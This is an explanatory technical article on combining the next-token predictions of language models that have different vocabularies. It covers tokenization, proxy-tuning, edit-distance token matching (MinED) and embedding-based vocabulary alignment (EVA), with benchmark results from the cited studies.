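# Combining the next-token predictions of language models that have different vocabularies

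## Why can two models' next-token distributions not simply be added?

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a single byte. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, a program picks one, and the model continues from the longer text. Several models can also generate a text together. Each computes its own probabilities, a rule combines them, and all the models continue from the token picked using the combined probabilities. Researchers do this to pool the knowledge of models with different strengths, or to let a small model trained to behave well steer a larger one that lacks that training.

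Xu, Lu and Zhang (2024) point out in *Bridging the Gap between Different Vocabularies for LLM Ensemble* that if every finished answer is wrong, choosing the best one still gives a wrong answer. Models that correct each other during generation may reach an answer that none of them would have reached alone. But models from different families use different sets of tokens, which Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* as a substantial obstacle to averaging predictions. According to their survey, methods that do not tackle this obstacle directly either borrow an existing remedy or assume that the models share the same tokens.

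### Tokens and vocabularies

A model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can read and write. The models used in *Determine-Then-Ensemble* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) have vocabularies ranging from 32,000 tokens (Llama 2) to 151,646 (Qwen2), with Yi-6B at 64,000 and DeepSeek-LLM-7B at 102,400.

The tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens and joins tokens back into text. Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025), in *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models*, define it as a vocabulary with an encoder and a decoder, subject to one condition: encoding any text and then decoding the result must return the same text. The condition does not hold in the other direction. Many token sequences spell the same text, and the encoder produces only one of them. A sequence is valid if it is the one the encoder would produce:

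$$\text{encode}(\text{decode}(\text{tokens})) = \text{tokens}$$

Most mainstream models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), a compression method from 1994 that language researchers adopted in 2016. To build a BPE tokenizer, a program repeatedly finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces in a large sample of text and makes that pair a new token, until the vocabulary reaches the desired size. The result is an ordered list of merges. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a modern tokenizer applies the list. It splits the text into chunks (roughly, words with the space before them), breaks each chunk into bytes, and goes through the merges in order, joining every adjacent pair that matches. No token can span two chunks.

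A tokenizer turns the chunk " James", with its leading space, into a single token if its merge list contains these merges in this order: "a" with "m", "J" with "am", the space with "Jam", "e" with "s", and " Jam" with "es". A tokenizer that lacks only the last merge returns two tokens, " Jam" and "es".

Vocabularies differ because each developer chooses its own sample of text and its own vocabulary size. A large vocabulary has room for long, specific tokens. In an example from Xu and colleagues, "subject" is one token in a large vocabulary and three ("sub", "je", "ct") in a small one. A model with longer tokens needs fewer steps to produce the same text.

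### From logits to the next token

At every step the model's network produces one raw score, or logit, for each entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If $s(t)$ is the logit of token $t$, its probability is

$$p(t) = \frac{e^{s(t)}}{\sum_u e^{s(u)}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. These probabilities together are the next-token distribution. Adding the same number to every logit changes nothing, since the factor cancels.

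The model generates text one token at a time. The tokenizer encodes the prompt, and the model computes a next-token distribution. A selection rule then picks either the most likely token (greedy decoding) or a random one in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). The program appends the token to the sequence and the model predicts again, until a token marks the end or the sequence reaches a length limit. The decoder turns the finished sequence back into text. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it.

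### Combining models that share a vocabulary

When two models have the same vocabulary, entry 4,191 stands for the same token in both, and the arithmetic is easy. The most common rule is a weighted average of the probabilities:

$$p(t) = \sum_i w_i\, p_i(t), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

This is the usual form of ensembling. For example, Yu, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Ceiling of the LLM Community*, asked which word does not belong among "tyre", "steering wheel", "car" and "engine". On its own, the model OpenChat answered "steering wheel". In the ensemble, at the step where the answer was due, OpenChat gave its highest probability, 0.714, to "ty", the start of "tyre". The other model, SOLAR, gave "car" a probability that rounds to 1. The average favoured "car", so the ensemble gave the correct answer.

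The other rule is to average the models' logits. This multiplies their probabilities (strictly, it takes a geometric mean and rescales), which is why Chijiwa and colleagues identify it with a "product of experts". The two rules can give very different results. Suppose there are only two tokens in the vocabulary, and one model gives the first token a probability of 0.90 while the other gives it 0.001. Averaging the probabilities gives about 0.45, while averaging the logits gives about 0.09. A low probability from one model can therefore nearly rule out a token when logits are averaged, but not when probabilities are averaged.

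Logit arithmetic also allows subtraction, and subtraction is what makes it useful for steering. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, start from a large model without the desired training (the target model) and a small model in two versions, before and after that training. At each step they compute

$$\tilde p(t) = \text{softmax}\big[\,s_{\text{target}}(t) + s_{\text{tuned}}(t) - s_{\text{untuned}}(t)\,\big]$$

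In terms of probabilities, the rule multiplies the large target model's probability for each token by the ratio $p_{\text{tuned}}(t)/p_{\text{untuned}}(t)$ and rescales. Suppose the target and the untuned small model both give a token 0.01, and the tuned small model gives it 0.20. Training raised the token's probability twentyfold in the small model, so the rule raises it twentyfold in the large one before rescaling. Tokens whose probabilities training did not change keep their relative weights. The rule does not change the large model's parameters.

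The method, proxy-tuning, can make even very unlikely tokens the most likely. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter (7B) model on arithmetic solutions that put four hash symbols before the final answer. When they used it to steer larger models, more than 99.7% of those models' solutions followed the same format.

In their main experiment, they steered the untuned Llama 2 70B with the untuned and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, and compared the result with Meta's 70B chat model. AlpacaFarm is a set of open-ended instructions, GSM consists of arithmetic word problems, ToxiGen measures how often a model's text is toxic, and TruthfulQA consists of misleading questions.

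| Model | AlpacaFarm, win rate | GSM, accuracy | ToxiGen, toxic share (lower is better) | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | TruthfulQA, open answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B chat alone | 82.5% | 23.0% | 0.0% | 55.9% | 81.3% |
| 70B untuned | 3.7% | 9.6% | 67.4% | 42.3% | 53.9% |
| 70B proxy-tuned | 88.0% | 32.0% | 0.0% | 59.2% | 85.1% |
| 70B chat | 90.4% | 51.8% | 0.0% | 68.3% | 79.6% |

On average over the five columns, proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap between the untuned 70B model and its chat version. It closed only about half the gap on GSM, but exceeded the chat model's score on open TruthfulQA answers. By the same measure, the 7B chat model alone (first row) already closes about three quarters of the gap, so the fair test of the method is how much the steered 70B model improves on the small model that steers it. The steered model did better in every column except ToxiGen, where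 neither model produced toxic text. On programming tasks, however, the steered 13B and 70B models scored below the small code model alone in three of four comparisons.

Liu and colleagues required all three models to have the same vocabulary, though the small models did not have to come from the target's family. The formula combines three numbers for one token $t$, which is meaningful only if $t$ is the same token in all three models. When averaging probabilities, one can treat a missing token as having probability 0. But the corresponding logit is $-\infty$, so if both small models lack the token, the formula includes $-\infty - (-\infty)$, which is undefined.

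### Different positions and different cuts

With different vocabularies, two separate things go wrong.

One reason is that the same position in two models' distributions can stand for different tokens. A next-token distribution is a list of numbers, and the model's vocabulary determines which token each number belongs to. In OLMo2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, position 9,906 is "Hello" and position 4,191 is " wor". In another model, those positions belong to whatever tokens its own tokenizer assigns to them. Adding the lists entry by entry would therefore add the probabilities of unrelated tokens, and the lists usually differ in length as well. Shared tokens, which have the same text in both vocabularies, can be matched by that text and their probabilities added. Tokens that only one model has cannot be matched this way.

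The other problem is that different tokenizers divide the same text at different points, which matching up their vocabulary entries does not fix. In *Overcoming Vocabulary Mismatch*, Shin, Ji and colleagues (2025) found that four models' tokenizers split the phrase "Probability, Uncertainty" into 4, 8, 6 and 7 tokens. Two models' third predictions may therefore be for different parts of the phrase.

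The cuts also affect what a probability refers to. The probability a model gives to " Jam" is the probability that the next token is exactly " Jam", not that the text continues with those letters. If " James" is a token of its own, the model may count most of the text that begins with " Jam" under " James". A model without that token has to count the same text under " Jam". So the probabilities two models give to an identically spelled token can cover different sets of continuations.

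Different vocabularies also cause a problem after the combined distribution has produced a choice, because each model needs that choice in its own tokens before it can continue. In the procedure of Yu and colleagues, each model's tokenizer re-encodes the chosen text and appends the result to that model's sequence. If the choice is " James", a model that has that token appends it, and a model that lacks it appends " Jam" and "es". Either way, the model receives the name as its tokenizer would normally encode it. But if the choice is " Jam", a model with a " James" token must continue from a point where its tokenizer would never have split the name. If "es" follows, the model's sequence contains " Jam" and "es", which spell the right text but are not the tokens its tokenizer would produce for it. Re-encoding the text from the beginning would restore " James", but only after "es" has been chosen,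 so the model would still have to predict what follows " Jam" from the unnatural split.

Models predict poorly after such cuts because they are trained only on the token sequence that their own encoder produces for each text. Hayase and colleagues measured the effect in the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo2. After "Hello", the model gave " world" a probability of 0.03. After "Hello" and " wor", it gave "ld" a probability of 0.0005, which is sixty times lower even though the text already included the first three letters of the word.

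When text is cut into tokens in a way that one model would not cut it, the damage can add up over a long answer. Yun, Ki and colleagues (2025), in *When to Ensemble*, describe an ensemble that picked "So" as the start of "Sofia", although one of its models has "Sofia" as a single token. That model then predicted a stray accented character, and the ensemble went on to repeat the error. They also tested UniTE, the 2024 method of Yao and colleagues, which combines only the likeliest tokens of each model. With Qwen2.5-7B and InternLM3-8B, UniTE slightly improved on the better model when the models answered the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Redux directly. When the models wrote out their reasoning on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, UniTE scored 59.6%, which is 15.2 points below the better model alone. The score rose to 77.6% once Yun and colleagues stopped the ensemble from combining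 predictions right after such a cut. The cuts probably had a substantial effect, but they may not explain the whole recovery, because Yun and colleagues also sharpened distributions that had become too flat.

### How much vocabularies overlap

How often this matters depends on how much the vocabularies overlap, and the published figures vary widely. Xu and colleagues found that TigerBot and LLaMA have 53% of tokens in common, as a share of one model's vocabulary. Shin and colleagues put the figure at 6.32% for Qwen2.5-Math and TinyLlama. Chijiwa and colleagues counted 63,552 tokens shared by Qwen2.5-3B and Falcon3-7B, or 42% of the Qwen vocabulary and 48% of the Falcon one. The counts in Yao and colleagues imply that Llama 3 and Qwen2 share 109,566 tokens, or 85% of the Llama 3 vocabulary and 72% of the Qwen2 one.

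But Yu and colleagues tokenized 5,000 common English words from an Oxford list with the tokenizers of several popular models and found that every pair of models split more than 90% of the words identically. For instance, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3 both split " alphabetically" into " alphabet" and "ically". They attribute this overlap to developers applying much the same algorithm to much the same web text.

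The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. Vocabulary overlap counts every entry once, however rare. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens includes many fragments of code, pieces of words in other scripts and uncommon names, which rarely appear in ordinary English. The word test counts only common English words. If each of the 5,000 words were a single token, together they would make up about 3% of Qwen's vocabulary, so even a 6% overlap could in principle contain them all.

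The overlap percentages also depend on which vocabulary's size is the denominator. TinyLlama has 32,000 tokens, so even if Qwen2.5-Math had all of them, they would make up only about 21% of Qwen's vocabulary. Some vocabularies also use different special characters to mark a leading space, and a count that compares raw entries misses pairs that differ only in that character. The word test did not include the pair with the 6% overlap, so it does not show that those two models split common words the same way.

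The 90% seems reassuring for short answers in plain English, but less so for long or technical ones. Yao and colleagues checked 100 model responses by hand and found that about 80% of the words were common ones, which the models split into tokens in the same way. They concluded that differences in vocabulary have little influence on ensembling. But their test leaves out the names, numbers, formulas and code that often determine whether an answer is right, and even rare differences add up over a long text. If only one word in a hundred were split differently, and such words fell at random, a 500-word answer would have less than a 1% chance of containing none. That fits the results of Yun and colleagues, where long reasoning suffered and direct answers did not.

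### The James example

This example, adapted from Yao and colleagues with invented probabilities, shows both mismatches. Two models continue the text "In 1616 the ruler of England was King". Model A has " James" in its vocabulary, but Model B does not, so it writes the name as " Jam" followed by "es".

| Next token | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| " James" | 0.50 | not in the vocabulary |
| " John" | 0.40 | 0.30 |
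| " Jam" | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| all other tokens | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Both models have the tokens " John" and " Jam". " John" means the same in both, but " Jam" does not. In model B, " Jam" is nearly always the beginning of "James", and the model gives "es" a probability of 0.95 after it. In model A, " Jam" stands for text that begins with those letters and continues with something other than "es".

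## Can tokens be matched by their spelling?

In the James example, model A gives half of its probability to " James", a token that model B lacks. To combine the two predictions, a program maps A's predictions into the vocabulary of B, which is called the pivot model. If the program keeps only the tokens that both models have, it discards A's most likely token. A looser rule, called MinED (short for minimum edit distance), moves the probability of each unmatched token to the most similarly spelled token in B's vocabulary.

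### Edit distance

The edit distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one into the other. A change inserts, deletes or replaces one character. If $d(i,j)$ is the distance between the first $i$ characters of one string and the first $j$ characters of the other, then

$$d(i,j) = \min\{\,d(i-1,j)+1,\;\; d(i,j-1)+1,\;\; d(i-1,j-1)+r\,\}$$

where $r$ is 0 if the two latest characters are the same and 1 if they differ. The three options stand for a deletion, an insertion and a replacement. For "James" and "Jam", the rule fills in this grid:

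| | (nothing) | J | a | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| J | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| a | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| m | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| e | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| s | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The distance between "James" and "Jam" is 2, the number in the bottom right corner, because "e" and "s" have to be deleted. "Games" is only one edit from "James", replacing the "J". So if model B has the token " Games", MinED maps " James" to it rather than to " Jam", the first token B uses to write the name.

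This changes the result. Suppose the program averages the two models with equal weights, and B gives " Games" almost no probability. Then " Games" gets 0.25, " Jam" 0.31 and " John" 0.35. The ensemble picks " John", although each model alone would have written "James". If the program had sent " James" to " Jam", " Jam" would have had 0.56 and won.

### Aligning two tokenizations of one text

MinED began as a way to prepare training data for distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). In *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning*, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2023) used distillation to train versions of Google's T5 with 250 million to 11 billion parameters to solve mathematics word problems. The teacher was a much larger OpenAI model, code-davinci-002. At every position of a worked solution, the student learned to reproduce the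 teacher's next-token distribution.

The teacher and the students cut the solutions into different tokens, so the program first had to find out which positions correspond. Fu and colleagues adapted a dynamic-programming method that biologists use to align sequences, the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm of 1970. Let $s_1,\dots,s_L$ and $t_1,\dots,t_N$ be the two token sequences for the same text, and let $c(s_i,t_j)$ be the edit distance between two tokens. The lowest total cost of aligning the first $i$ tokens with the first $j$ is

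$$f(i,j) = c(s_i,t_j) + \min\{\,f(i-1,j),\; f(i,j-1),\; f(i-1,j-1)\,\}$$

Each step can move forward in one sequence or in both, so one token may be paired with several. For example, model A splits the text " King James ruled" into " King", " James" and " ruled", while model B splits it into " King", " Jam", "es" and " ruled". Pairing " James" with both " Jam" (2 edits) and "es" (4 edits) gives a total of 6 edits, since the other tokens are identical. Pairing "es" with " ruled" instead would raise the total to 7, so the algorithm chooses the first alignment, which is correct.

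Fu and colleagues copied the teacher's distribution wherever one teacher token corresponded to exactly one student token. Everywhere else, including at " James", they replaced it with a one-hot distribution, which puts all the probability on the token that comes next in the text. At those positions, the student learned nothing about the probabilities the teacher gave to other tokens. They could use only the teacher's five most likely tokens at each position because OpenAI's interface returned no others, but these five usually held nearly all the probability.

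### From identical tokens to similar ones

Wan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Fusion of Large Language Models*, kept the alignment of positions but relaxed the requirement that tokens match exactly. Their method, FuseLLM, trains one model on the combined distributions of several. It applies MinED in two stages:

1. It aligns the positions with the recurrence above. Exact matching rejects a position where one model has "get" and the other "gets", and falls back on a one-hot distribution. MinED accepts the pair.
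2. At each accepted position, it aligns the vocabulary entries. Shared tokens keep their probabilities, and every other token goes to its nearest spelling. In an example by Wan and colleagues, "immediately" has a probability of 0.03 and the other vocabulary offers "immediate". Exact matching drops the 0.03, while MinED moves it to "immediate".

*Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) points out that the second stage is greedy, because it matches each token to its nearest counterpart even if other tokens already have the same match. The direction of matching therefore matters. If the method matches each foreign token to its nearest pivot token, several probabilities can be added to one entry, but the total stays at 1. If it matches each pivot token to its nearest foreign token and copies the probability, it may count some probabilities twice and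 lose others.

The matches do not depend on the text, so a program can compute them once and store them in a table. It needs to search only for tokens without an exact match. *Ensemble Learning for Heterogeneous Large Language Models with Deep Parallel Collaboration* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) counts 103,168 tokens in InternLM-20B's vocabulary and 64,000 in Yi-6B's, with 50,362 in common. Mapping InternLM's other 52,806 tokens into Yi's vocabulary takes about 3.4 billion comparisons. If a typical token has six characters, each comparison fills a grid of 36 cells, which makes about 120 billion small steps in total. A fast program could probably do this in minutes.

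Wan and colleagues tested the looser matching by training Llama 2 7B on the distributions of three models with about 7 billion parameters each: Llama 2 itself, OpenLLaMA and MPT. Big-Bench Hard consists mostly of reasoning tasks, MultiPL-E of programming tasks, and the commonsense tests of multiple-choice questions.

| Training of Llama 2 7B | Big-Bench Hard | MultiPL-E | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
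| On the text alone | 40.44 | 14.83 | 63.86 |
| With distributions, exact matching | 41.57 | 15.49 | 64.24 |
| With distributions, MinED | 41.75 | 15.56 | 64.56 |

MinED scored higher than exact matching on all three, by 0.07 to 0.32 points. Exact matching alone gave most of the gain on reasoning and programming, and about half of it on the commonsense questions. *FuseChat* (2024), a follow-up by an overlapping team, got better results than with either method by using a table built from statistics on which tokens correspond in the training data.

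Errors in such a table also do less harm in training than when models write a new text together. In FuseLLM, predicting the real text had a weight of 0.9, and imitating the other models had a weight of only 0.1. For each text, the program used only the source model whose distributions best predicted that text, so a badly mapped distribution was less likely to be chosen. Neither safeguard is available when models write a new text together, because there is no correct next token to check against.

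### MinED during generation

*Pack of LLMs* (Mavromatis, Karypis and Karypis, 2024) used MinED to combine models as they generate. The program measures how well each model predicts the user's prompt and takes the best one's tokenizer as its reference. It splits the text with this tokenizer and replaces each token with its nearest spelling in the other model's vocabulary to form that model's input. The other model computes its logits, and the program maps them back to the reference vocabulary with a stored table, then takes a weighted sum of the models' logits.

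The table therefore distorts both the text given to model B and the prediction it returns. If model B received " Games" wherever the text has " James", it would be continuing a different sentence. Re-encoding the text, as Yu and colleagues do, avoids this. Mavromatis and colleagues call aligning tokenizers an open problem and expect a better technique to improve their results, which they measured as accuracy on question answering and classification tasks.

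Using MinED during generation also removes a check that is possible in training. In training, the text is already complete, so the program can detect where the two models split it differently and fall back on a one-hot distribution there. *Bridging the Tokenizer Gap* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) found that 29% to 45% of MinED's training targets were one-hot when Llama 2 7B was the teacher and the small GPT-2 was the student. During generation, the next token does not exist yet, so the program combines the models' predictions without being able to check whether they will split the text differently.

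Huang and colleagues tested how well this works by using MinED as a comparison for their own method, DeePEn, which maps predictions through token embeddings. For each benchmark, they combined the best two and the best four of six models with 6 to 20 billion parameters. MMLU, ARC-C and PIQA are multiple-choice tests, GSM8K consists of math word problems, and TriviaQA and NQ ask for short factual answers.

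| Benchmark | Best single model | MinED, two models | MinED, four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.25 | 65.04 (+1.79) | 65.61 (+2.36) |
| ARC-C | 75.81 | 77.35 (+1.54) | 78.68 (+2.87) |
| PIQA | 76.15 | 78.98 (+2.83) | 77.87 (+1.72) |
| GSM8K | 53.90 | 18.50 (−35.40) | 56.56 (+2.66) |
| TriviaQA | 74.32 | 72.30 (−2.02) | 71.62 (−2.70) |
| NQ | 28.67 | 28.45 (−0.22) | 29.50 (+0.83) |

MinED improved on the best single model in every multiple-choice test, but on GSM8K with two models, it lost about two thirds of the correct answers. The models did not cause this loss, because the same pair scored 55.42 when DeePEn combined them.

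### Broken words

Huang and colleagues traced the losses to incomplete words. One question was which American state the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum is in. The pivot model's most likely token was "M", and the other model's was "Mass". MinED mapped "Mass" to "ass", which then had the highest average, and the ensemble answered "assachusetts". Another question was which Lloyd Webber musical had its US premiere in December 1993. The pivot model's most likely token was "S", and the other model's was "Sun", as in "Sunset Boulevard". MinED mapped "Sun" to "un", and the ensemble answered "unmasked".

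In both cases the models predicted the same beginning for the answer, but the mapping made their predictions differ. "Mass" is one edit from "ass" and three from "M", so "ass" is the closer match by edit distance. But edit distance counts a missing first letter the same as a missing last letter, and the difference matters for a model that writes from left to right. The ensemble can still write "Massachusetts" after "M", but after "ass" it cannot go back to add the missing letter.

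Multiple-choice tests hide this fault. On MMLU, ARC-C and PIQA, Huang and colleagues counted the option with the highest likelihood as the answer. Probability that has moved to "ass" or "un" does no harm there, since neither is an option. Where the options are single letters, the vocabularies probably share them, so there is no need to search for similar spellings. The ensemble also never has to continue from its own mistake. On GSM8K it writes out a chain of calculations, and any broken word or number can spoil the rest. Trivia answers are only a few tokens long, so this has fewer chances to happen, which fits the much smaller losses on TriviaQA and NQ.

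Huang and colleagues do not explain why four models did so much better than two on GSM8K, but their vocabulary counts suggest a reason. The two best models were Skywork-13B and InternLM-20B. If Skywork was the pivot, 60% of InternLM's tokens had no exact match and were matched to Skywork tokens with similar spellings, and InternLM's predictions had half the weight. The two models added next, Tigerbot-13B and Mistral-7B, share about 80% of their tokens with Skywork. Adding them would have cut InternLM's weight to a quarter and brought in mostly well-matched predictions. If InternLM was the pivot, the added models would also have matched it better than Skywork did.

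*Harnessing Consistency for Robust Test-Time LLM Ensemble* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a newer test, found smaller losses for MinED on GSM8K. It combined models such as Llama 3 8B and InternLM2.5-7B. MinED scored 79.51 on GSM8K with two models and 81.65 with three, against 82.69 for the best single model. On TriviaQA it scored 67.50 with two models and 59.63 with three, against 72.13 for the best single model. Its average over six benchmarks was the lowest of the four mapping methods tested. This time MinED also scored below the best single model on PIQA and MMLU, which Zeng and colleagues scored by exact match. The scoring may be part of the reason, though the other three methods also scored below the best single model on MMLU.

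Zeng and colleagues then tried to correct for wrong matches during generation. They noticed that a wrongly mapped token's probability tends to lie far from the average of all the models. Their method gives such tokens less weight, and gives more weight to models that are confident and agree with the others. With three models, MinED's average score rose from 59.11 to 65.51. This was the largest gain of the four methods and brought MinED level with the other three. It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from suppressing bad matches, because the method changed both kinds of weight at once.

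### Why a nearer spelling is not a better match

Matching tokens by nearest spelling works for some pairs. *TiTok* (2025), which uses MinED as a baseline for distillation, gives the examples "color" and "colour", and "analysis" and "analyses". But *Probabilistic Token Alignment for Large Language Model Fusion* (2025) objects that the method relies on the surface form of words. Similar spelling is weak evidence of similar meaning.

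*Enhancing Cross-Tokenizer Knowledge Distillation with Contextual Dynamical Mapping* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists some failures of nearest-spelling search, which matched " fights" to "weights" and " publishers" to "gepubliceerd", the Dutch word for "published". If the leading space counts as a character, " fights" is two edits from both "weights" and "fight", so edit distance does not favor the related word.

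In the same paper, the extra matches barely helped a Qwen2-0.5B student learn from a Phi-3-mini teacher. Averaged over five tests of following instructions, the student scored 24.07 without a teacher and 24.24 with exact matching, which covered 65% of the vocabulary. Nearest-spelling search raised the coverage to over 99%, but the score only to 24.32. A variant that also constrains the prefix, taken from the 2024 method Cross-model Control, scored 24.12.

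Their own method did better with fewer matches. It searches only the 100 most likely tokens at the current position, and accepts a match only if the edit distance, divided by the token's length, is below 0.3. This covered 87% of the vocabulary and scored 25.10. Loosening the limit to 0.5 lowered the score to 24.31. The restriction to likely tokens probably matters as much as the limit. In the James example, the limit alone would accept " Games" (one edit in six characters) and reject " Jam" (two in six). But " Games" is unlikely after "the ruler of England was King", so it would probably not be among the candidates.

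Matching tokens by spelling can fail even when the spellings are identical, as Wang and colleagues show with the phrase "the flag carrier". The teacher splits "carrier" into "car" and "rier", while the student has the whole word as one token. After "flag", the teacher's most likely next token is "car". The student also has a token "car", so the match is exact, and the student learns to write "the flag car". A better similarity measure would not help, because the spelling distance is already zero.

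MinED pairs each token with a single token, so it cannot match " James" to its correct counterpart in model B, which is " Jam" followed by "es". *X-Token* (2026) therefore maps one token to several. Wang and colleagues instead join the teacher's predicted token to the neighbouring pieces of the word and re-encode the result with the student's tokenizer. They found that the teacher's top prediction, once converted, was the student's correct next token 62% to 85% of the time with MinED, depending on the dataset, and 95% to 98% of the time with re-encoding.

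## Can the mapping be computed from token embeddings?

Spelling search can match " fights" to "weights" because it compares only letters. A language model's token embeddings reflect how each token is used, and two methods from 2024, EVA and DeePEn, compute the mapping from these embeddings.

### Token embeddings

Before a model processes a token, it looks up the token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. In Llama 2 7B, each embedding has 4,096 numbers. Training adjusts these numbers, and tokens that occur in similar contexts tend to end up with similar embeddings. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

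Two models' embeddings cannot be compared number by number, because each training run produces its own coordinate system. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers. One model places " king" at (1, 0) and " queen" at (0.8, 0.6), while another places them at (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). Rotating the first model's points by 90 degrees counterclockwise gives the second model's points. If the first model also has the token " monarch" at (0.96, 0.28), the same rotation moves it to (−0.28, 0.96), and the second model's nearest token to that point is a good candidate for the counterpart of " monarch".

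The rotation can be computed from the shared tokens " king" and " queen" and then applied to every other token. Real embedding spaces do not line up this neatly, but two models usually share tens of thousands of tokens, which is plenty of data for finding the best approximate fit. Some of this data is misleading because the fit assumes that both models use a shared token the same way, which is false for " Jam" in the James example.

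### Fitting a map between two models

In EVA ("Ensemble LLMs via Vocabulary Alignment"), Xu and colleagues use the model with the largest vocabulary as the pivot. If the pivot had a small vocabulary, the ensemble would often pick a fragment such as "sub". A model that has "subject" as one token might then split the fragment into "s" and "ub", which it wouldn't do with the whole word. With the largest vocabulary, the ensemble can pick "subject", and a model with a smaller vocabulary splits it in its usual way. This rule also doesn't require knowing which model performs best.

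EVA then looks for a matrix $U$ that moves the other model's embeddings as close as possible to the pivot's. If $e_Q(t)$ and $e_P(t)$ are the embeddings of a shared token $t$ in the other model and in the pivot, the objective is

$$\min_U \sum_{t\ \text{shared}} \lVert e_Q(t)\,U - e_P(t)\rVert^2$$

This is a least-squares fit. Xu and colleagues use VecMap, a toolkit built to align the word embeddings of two human languages using a bilingual dictionary. Here the shared tokens replace the dictionary. VecMap rescales the embeddings before and after the fit, but its core step allows only rotations and reflections, which preserve lengths and angles. With that restriction, the problem has an exact solution. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the shared tokens' embeddings as rows. A singular value decomposition, a standard way of factoring a matrix, gives $X^\top Y = A\Sigma B^\top$, and the best map is $U =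 AB^\top$. So EVA does not have to train either language model.

Huang and colleagues tried to run EVA for comparison and found that the toolkit works only if both models' embeddings have the same length. Larger models usually have longer embeddings, so this would rule out many pairs of a small guide and a large target. One could possibly avoid this by computing the matches from two models of similar size and reusing them for larger models with the same vocabularies. Xu and colleagues did combine models of 6, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Their ensemble scored 71.52 on the word problems of ASDiv, compared with 67.80 for the best of the four models.

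### Scoring and pruning the matches

Once both sets of embeddings are in one space, EVA scores every pair of tokens. Plain cosine has a known flaw for this purpose: some tokens lie close to a great many others and would become the match for all of them. Cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS), which Lample and colleagues introduced in 2018 for translating words, corrects for it. For a token $x$ from the other model and a pivot token $y$,

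$$\text{CSLS}(x,y) = 2\cos(x,y) - r_P(x) - r_Q(y)$$

where $r_P(x)$ is the average cosine between $x$ and its $k$ nearest pivot tokens, and $r_Q(y)$ is the average cosine between $y$ and its $k$ nearest tokens from the other model. Suppose $x$ has a cosine of 0.60 with one pivot token and 0.55 with another. The first has close neighbours everywhere, so its $r_Q$ is 0.8, while the second has an $r_Q$ of 0.5. Leaving out $r_P(x)$, which is the same for both, the scores are 0.4 and 0.6, so the second token wins.

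The published commands of Xu and colleagues set $k$ to 1. With that setting, the full formula cannot exceed 0, because a pair's cosine cannot be higher than either token's highest cosine. Yet the scores in their paper go up to 0.90. The program probably leaves out $r_P(x)$, which does not affect the ranking of the candidates for $x$. If so, two tokens that are each other's nearest neighbours would get their plain cosine as a score.

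Xu and colleagues inspected the scores for matches from Llama 2 to Baichuan2, a Chinese model:

| Score | Typical match | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 1.0 | the same token | " your" → " your" (0.90) |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | a small difference in form | " use" → " Use" (0.51) |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | a related word or a translation | " use" → " utilize" (0.32) |
| below 0.1 | mostly unrelated | "hex" → the Chinese word for "rhombus" (0.03) |

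Edit distance is unlikely to pair " use" with " utilize" and could not pair it with its Chinese translation, which also scored 0.32. They estimate that about 82% of the vocabulary got a meaningful match.

A full table for these two models would have about 4 billion scores. EVA prunes it with three rules:

1. For each token, it keeps only the ten highest scores.
2. It deletes every score below 0.1.
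3. If a token still has at least five matches and their scores are nearly equal (a variance of 0.0001 or less), it deletes them all.

The third rule targets tokens that have no meaning by themselves, such as those that stand for one raw byte. These scored about 0.77 with many other tokens, including unrelated bytes. The pruned table takes up only about 1 MB, but a token whose matches have all been pruned loses all its probability, even if the pivot has an identical token. A program could match raw bytes perfectly by their text, but EVA uses text only to fit the mapping.

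### Combining the predictions

At each step of generation, EVA cuts every model's distribution down to its 320 likeliest tokens and multiplies it by the table. If $q(t)$ is the other model's probability for token $t$, and $W(t,u)$ is the score that links $t$ to pivot token $u$, the mapped prediction is

$$p(u) = \sum_t q(t)\,W(t,u)$$

EVA then averages the pivot's own prediction and the mapped ones with equal weights.

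The scores in $W$ are similarities, so a token's scores need not add up to 1, and the published equations never rescale the result to do so. The four imperfect matches that Xu and colleagues list for " use" have scores of 0.51, 0.40, 0.32 and 0.32, which add up to 1.55 before counting any exact match. A probability of 0.5 on " use" would therefore put about 0.78 on these four tokens. A token with a single match at 0.3 would lose 70% of its probability. So a model's influence on the average varies from token to token.

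The total does not matter by itself because the program picks the highest entry, and giving doubtful matches less weight makes sense. However, small amounts from several tokens can add up on one pivot token that none of the models favoured.

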